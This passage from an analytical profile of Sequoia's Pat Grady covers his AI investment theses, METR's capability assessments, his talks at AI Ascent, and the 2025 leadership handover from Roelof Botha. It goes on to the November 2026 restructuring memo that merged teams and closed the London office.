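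METR's rules also exclude some of what Grady and Huang imagined doing with a century of work. They suggested cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials, which would take 100 working years at an hour each. METR would count that as a one-hour task done 200,000 times, because many agents could share it. The work would be useful, but it does not require an agent that can stay on task for a century.

METR's latest tests support the 2024 essay's caution about open-ended work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require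 judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Grady and Huang said agents could already do some jobs, including AI research. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A model can be a useful researcher without fully automating the work, so METR's assessment limits the claim more than it refutes it.

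### AI Ascent

Sequoia has held AI Ascent, its conference for AI founders and researchers, every year since 2023. In his opening talk in 2024, Sequoia Capital's *The AI opportunity* (2024), Grady made the argument about services that the *Act o1* essay repeated that autumn. He said cloud computing had replaced software with other software, in a market that had reached about $650 billion. AI could replace services, a market that started at "possibly tens of trillions". He called this a hypothesis, but also perhaps the greatest opportunity to create value that mankind had ever known. He expected 40 or 50 AI companies to pass $1 billion in revenue within 10 or 15 years.

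Huang spoke after him and gave less flattering numbers, saying the industry had spent about $50 billion on Nvidia chips in a year while generative AI startups were bringing in around $3 billion.

By the 2025 event, Grady was talking about the market's demand for AI. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025) quotes him calling it a "tremendous sucking sound" and reports that he urged his audience to move as fast as they could without letting up.

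Grady gave more specific advice at Sequoia's AI Ascent conference on 20 April 2026, attended by more than 150 people, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. He told founders building on the labs' models to "get MAD", according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). M stands for moats, or lasting advantages, which he wanted founders to build starting from the customer, much as he and Huang had concluded in 2023. A stands for affordance, a design term for making it obvious how to use a product. D stands for the diffusion gap, his term for the difference between what AI models can do and what the largest American companies have put to use. The gap is an opening for startups, but it also suggests that the AGI he had announced in January had not yet changed much inside those companies.

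### Training Data

Sequoia's podcast, Training Data, was running by autumn 2024, when *Act o1* cited a new episode with OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. The guests are mostly AI researchers and founders, and Sequoia's partners take turns hosting. Huang and Andrew Reed interviewed Parag Agrawal of Parallel, which builds web tools for AI agents, in an episode Sequoia was promoting in August 2026.

Grady was also still hosting episodes. That same month, the Sequoia Capital homepage carried one on drug design at Chai Discovery, which he presented with Sonali Singh. Chai is one of his 2026 investments, so he had a stake in the company.

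### The Boston College briefing

In late September 2026, Grady recorded a 15-minute briefing for the investment committee of Boston College, where he is a trustee and whose money Sequoia helps to invest. This second-hand account comes from *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026), a newsletter for people in finance and technology.

By that account, Grady dated the arrival of AGI to November 2025, when Claude Code and Opus 4.5 showed that agents could do long, complex work. He again compared the $650 billion software market with the services market, now valued at $10 trillion to $20 trillion. He returned to the diffusion gap, calling it the biggest opportunity for startups. He also described AI labs building large consulting operations that compete directly with application companies, so the separation he and Huang expected in 2022 has still not happened.

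In seven recent Sequoia investments, the startups' valuations rose by an average factor of about 31 within a month. Beliūnas links this to "two-step" deals, a name that suggests a cheap first purchase followed quickly by a round at a much higher price. One company could account for most of that average. If six valuations had doubled, a 205-fold rise in the seventh would produce the same result. The gains also remain unrealized until Sequoia can sell its shares.

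## Leading Sequoia with Alfred Lin since November 2025

On 4 November 2025, Sequoia posted a letter on X in which Roelof Botha handed the role of steward to Grady and Alfred Lin. Botha praised their "fearlessness and resilience" and wrote that they did not avoid difficult conversations. Garfinkle (2025) reports in *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia's steward* that Botha would stay on as an adviser and keep his board seats.

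Lin was 53, ten years older than Grady. He had joined Sequoia in 2010 after an early career at the shoe retailer Zappos, and was best known for backing Airbnb and DoorDash. He had run early-stage investing for about as long as Grady had run growth, so between them they covered every stage of a startup's life. Both commented on X that day and spoke at greater length in December on Uncapped with Jack Altman. According to StationLM's summary of the episode, also titled *Uncapped with Jack Altman*, they praised their team, including Andrew Reed and Luciana Lixandru, who was to run the firm's 2026 offsite.

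### How the handover came about

A source close to the situation told Garfinkle that Botha made way for two people who were ready, which is the most favorable account of the change. Confluence VC Weekly's *Sequoia Part I*, a newsletter's history of the firm, calls the transition orderly and notes that there was no lawsuit or leaked memo. This is evidence that the handover went smoothly, but it does little to show who wanted it.

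Bloomberg's reporters heard that the decision was unanimous and that the partners who made it included Botha himself and former stewards. One person compared the vote to choosing a pope, according to *Sequoia Capital shakes things up with leadership change* (Clark, 2025).

Other reporters concluded that the partners had pushed Botha out. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was asked to step aside after some of them raised concerns about his leadership style. Newcomer, Dotan and Renbarger (2025) agreed in *Sequoia's Unexpected Steward Shakeup*. According to them, the partnership made the decision, Botha did not set the timetable, and he ultimately joined the others in supporting the new leaders. In the preceding weeks, he had been giving interviews as if he expected to stay in the job.

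The Financial Times published the most detailed account, based on ten people close to the firm. TBPN Digest's second-hand summary, *Sequoia's Roelof Botha ousted by senior partners in internal revolt* (2025), says that Lin, Grady and Reed intervened with the backing of the wider firm and of Doug Leone, Botha's predecessor. One person described a revolt against an "imperial" style of leadership. The summary also names Reed as Grady's co-leader of the growth funds, whom earlier descriptions had left unnamed.

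The vote could have been unanimous even if Botha was forced out, provided he gave in beforehand, and Newcomer and colleagues describe something close to that. The sources are anonymous, and some may have wanted to justify removing him. Still, several news organisations reported the pressure from partners, while the gentler account comes mainly from Sequoia and people sympathetic to the firm. Grady therefore probably helped bring about the change that gave him and Lin the job.

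The reasons are harder to establish. Botha had an excellent record as an investor. He had backed YouTube and Instagram, and Sequoia said it had distributed $52 billion since he became steward for the US and Europe in 2017. Newcomer and colleagues mostly blamed his brusque management and, to some extent, his caution on AI. They added that his investments seemed to get worse after he took the top job.

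They gave little weight to the dispute over Shaun Maguire, a partner who posted inflammatory political messages on X. Sequoia's chief operating officer, Sumaiya Balbale, had resigned over posts she considered Islamophobic, and Maguire's comments about Zohran Mamdani, then New York's mayor-elect, had upset founders and some limited partners in the Middle East. Several people told Bloomberg that none of this affected the decision. Lin and Grady still inherited the dispute. Clark reported that they wanted Sequoia to look less partisan, but Maguire stayed and helped the firm pursue deals under them.

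### Who was cautious about AI

Accounts of the handover disagree about which side wanted to spend more on foundation models. TBPN Digest says in its main points that Botha pushed for aggressive bets on them while Grady and Lin preferred applications. Later in the same summary, it says only that Botha "may have" done so, and adds that Sequoia had been more cautious about AI than its rivals.

*Sequoia halverar antalet partners* (Colliander, 2026), a later Swedish article based largely on a Financial Times investigation, instead describes a firm that held back under Botha. Sequoia warned of a glut of chips in 2023. In 2024 it warned of an AI bubble and stayed out of two OpenAI funding rounds, when OpenAI was worth $157 billion. By March 2026 OpenAI's valuation was more than five times as high.

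Sequoia's first investment in OpenAI was small, about $20 million in 2021 at a $20 billion valuation, according to TBPN Digest. The 2021 tender offer suggested a lower valuation, but measured from $20 billion, OpenAI's valuation had risen about 43-fold by March 2026. Sequoia later added to its stake. When OpenAI raised money at a $260 billion valuation, while Botha still led the firm, Sequoia offered $1 billion but was able to invest only a fraction of that.

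The first version, in which Botha pressed for foundation models and Lin and Grady resisted, is hard to believe because Sequoia invested far more in foundation model companies after Botha left. But it would be too simple to blame Botha for the missed rounds and credit his successors with the recovery. Grady was leading or co-leading growth investing in 2024, when he compared foundation models to databases, warned investors off AI infrastructure and championed application companies. No published account shows how he or Lin voted on the OpenAI rounds, and the $1 billion offer suggests that Sequoia had begun to change its mind before the handover.

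### The first year

Leone returned as chairman. Confluence VC Weekly reports that he did so at the time of the handover and took an active investing role, so Grady was again working with the man who had trained him.

In January 2026 Sequoia joined a funding round for Anthropic led by GIC and Coatue. The Next Web's *Sequoia raises $7 billion for its biggest-ever late-stage fund* describes this as a break with the venture convention against backing direct competitors. Founders tell their investors a great deal and may not want them to back a rival too. Sequoia had already departed from the convention, though, by holding stakes in both OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

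During 2026 Sequoia put more than $2 billion into Anthropic, according to Colliander, at least a hundred times its first investment in OpenAI. It also invested heavily in OpenAI's latest round, which raised $122 billion in total.

Grady and Lin divided the work in Sequoia's campaign to invest in the chip startup Etched. Grady flew with co-founder Robert Wachen, and Lin took partners to Etched's headquarters in San Jose to look at its chip designs. Wachen also visited Maguire's home in Los Angeles, The Information reported.

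On 16 April, Bloomberg reported that Sequoia had raised about $7 billion for its "expansion strategy", which makes its latest-stage investments in the US and Europe. This was the first new fund under Lin and Grady and roughly double the previous expansion fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sequoia's New Leaders Raise About $7 Billion for Biggest Bets* (2026). AI companies' need for computing power explains much of the increase. An ordinary venture fund is too small to take a meaningful share of a $122 billion round.

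Relations with Botha worsened in June, when he joined the board of Musk's SpaceX without telling Sequoia first. The appointment restricted the firm's ability to trade its roughly $20 billion of SpaceX shares, presumably because a director has inside information. Colliander calls this the definitive break. Sequoia says it still works closely with Botha, who declined to comment.

### "The Sequoia of Tomorrow"

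Exactly a year after the handover, on 4 November 2026, Sequoia's seven general partners published a memo on X called "The Sequoia of Tomorrow". Dina (2026), in *‘We simply don’t see the need’*, lists the main changes:

- Sequoia merged its early-stage and growth teams.
- It dropped the Monday partner meeting.
- It closed its London office, which had opened in 2020.
- It shut Arc, its accelerator (a short programme for groups of very young companies), and Scouts, which gave founders and other well-connected people Sequoia's money to invest in startups they came across.
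- It had raised about $10 billion in new funds.

Lin and Grady had also halved the number of general partners, according to Colliander, which implies there were about 14 when they took over.

The partners argued that 20 years of expansion into "multiple businesses in multiple geos" had required a management hierarchy, which then "crept over into the investing team". They wanted founders to be able to draw on the whole firm, whichever partner had led the investment. They wrote of the Monday meeting that "Founders shouldn't have to adhere to our process". According to Webindia123's *Sequoia Capital restructures global operations, raises USD 10 billion in new funds* (2026), they said they were aiming for better investments rather than a larger firm, and named AI, space, biology and reindustrialisation as their areas of interest.

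A person who had worked with Botha told the Financial Times that he loved process and hierarchy and the rest of the team did not. But all this is hard to read as a judgment on Botha alone, because Leone, now back as chairman, had a large part in the expansion. 投中网's *红杉怎么活成了自己“最讨厌”的样子？* (2026), a Chinese trade publication's critique of the memo, reports that Leone wrote a page in 2004 on why Sequoia should look beyond Silicon Valley. He feared that the next great technology companies might come from China or India and that Sequoia would have nobody there to find them.

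### The $10 billion and the Sequoia Capital Fund

The $10 billion probably includes the $7 billion expansion fund. 投中网 treats the memo's figure as the fundraising that the press had been reporting since April, though it notes that the partners did not say whether the money was in one fund or several. *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and 'reindustrialization'* (Dina, 2026) is the main evidence for two separate sums. The August article says that the $10 billion commitment "extends" the ambition of the $7 billion fund, but that wording fits either reading. Separate sums would total $17 billion, a figure that appears in none of these reports.

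A week before the handover, Sequoia had also announced a $200 million seed fund and a $750 million venture fund. Even if the partners counted those, the total is just under $8 billion, which leaves about $2 billion unexplained. The expansion fund may have grown after April, or Sequoia may have another fund it has not described.

投中网 also mocks Sequoia for raising money to invest in late-stage companies and then, a few months later, abolishing the distinction between early and late, which is unfair because one team can invest from several funds. A better objection is that partners who say they do not want a larger firm have raised one of the largest pools of money in Sequoia's history. The firm can stay small and still invest that money if fewer people make bigger investments, which is roughly what it has done with Anthropic.

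The fate of the Sequoia Capital Fund is less clear. Venture funds normally have a fixed life, but from 2021 Sequoia's limited partners invested in one permanent fund that held shares in listed companies. Sequoia said at the time that this fund would finance smaller closed-end funds, which would back startups and return the proceeds to it. Investments would no longer have "expiration dates", so Sequoia could hold a company's shares for decades.

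Colliander, following the Financial Times, writes that Lin and Grady have dismantled this fund, which Botha created. 投中网 says they simplified its structure. The first account is more reliable because it comes from an investigation that drew on current and former staff and investors, while the second is a passing remark in a commentary. Sequoia has therefore probably abandoned the permanent fund as its central structure, but it is unclear how far the winding-up has gone or what has happened to the shares.

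### London, Arc and Scouts

The partners wrote that closing London was "not about the team". They expected Europe to keep producing exceptional companies and thought they could support those companies from California.

Two of the four London partners, Lixandru and Julien Bek, chose to stay in Europe and are keeping their board seats. Lixandru, who turned down a move to San Francisco, remains a Sequoia partner but will invest her own money in European founders. Anas Biad is moving to San Francisco. George Robson had not made his plans clear when Butcher (2026) reported the news in *Sequoia shuts London office in shock European retreat*. Butcher expected European investors and founders to take the closure as a vote of no confidence.

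Investment results may have mattered more than the memo indicates. Bloomberg reported that some of Sequoia's European investments had returned little, according to 凤凰网's *押中苹果英伟达的风投之王，关闭了欧洲大本营* (2026), a Chinese summary. For example, the British chip company Graphcore was sold to SoftBank in 2024 for less than it had raised from investors. Sequoia also didn't need a London office for its most prominent recent European deals. Lin and Huang led the investment in AI researcher David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, from San Francisco, and US-based partners led the one in the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. These deals are the best support for the partners' argument, but any large investor would have noticed both companies, and a local office is most useful for finding companies that are not yet known.

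The same concern applies to Scouts. Early scouts included the investor Jason Calacanis, who led Sequoia to Uber, and Sam Altman, who helped it find Stripe. Botha said in October 2025 that the early scout fund had returned 26 times its money, according to 投中网. Uber and Stripe, both from around 2010, may account for most of that, so the figure is a poor guide to what recent scouts were finding. HedgeCo.Net, a hedge fund news site, asked in *Sequoia Capital Is Closing Its London Office and Flattening Its Partner Structure* (2026) whether Sequoia would now see fewer young companies outside its usual circle. Nobody will know for several years, because any companies it misses will take that long to become valuable.

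One of the Financial Times's sources complained more broadly that Lin and Grady were erasing Sequoia's own legacy rather than Botha's and making the firm hard to tell apart from its competitors. 投中网 argued that formal procedures let partners check one another, and that the memo did not explain which checks would survive. It was concerned that with half as many general partners and no regular meeting, a few people could end up deciding everything.

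### Grady's part

All seven general partners signed the memo, and the published accounts don't show which changes were Grady's idea. Merging the teams abolished the separate growth practice that he had led or co-led since 2015. The clearest evidence of what he wanted is the Uncapped interview of December 2025, eleven months before the memo.

There he summed up his view of the partners' votes as "Presence of conviction is what matters" and his approach to managing the partners as "freedom within frameworks". On the podcast All-In that October, Botha had instead stressed reaching decisions by consensus and having partners challenge one another, according to 投中网.

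The difference is one of degree, since Sequoia still tests ideas that everybody likes. Bek told 20VC a few months before the memo that when a company scores mostly sevens and eights, the firm appoints someone to argue against it, and the partners imagine how the investment might fail. Grady's finding supports that practice, because it implies that broad agreement shouldn't reassure the partners. It also supports giving individual partners more freedom, as the memo promises. But a partner with strong conviction can be badly wrong, and Grady has said that his own certainty once made Sequoia miss outstanding companies.
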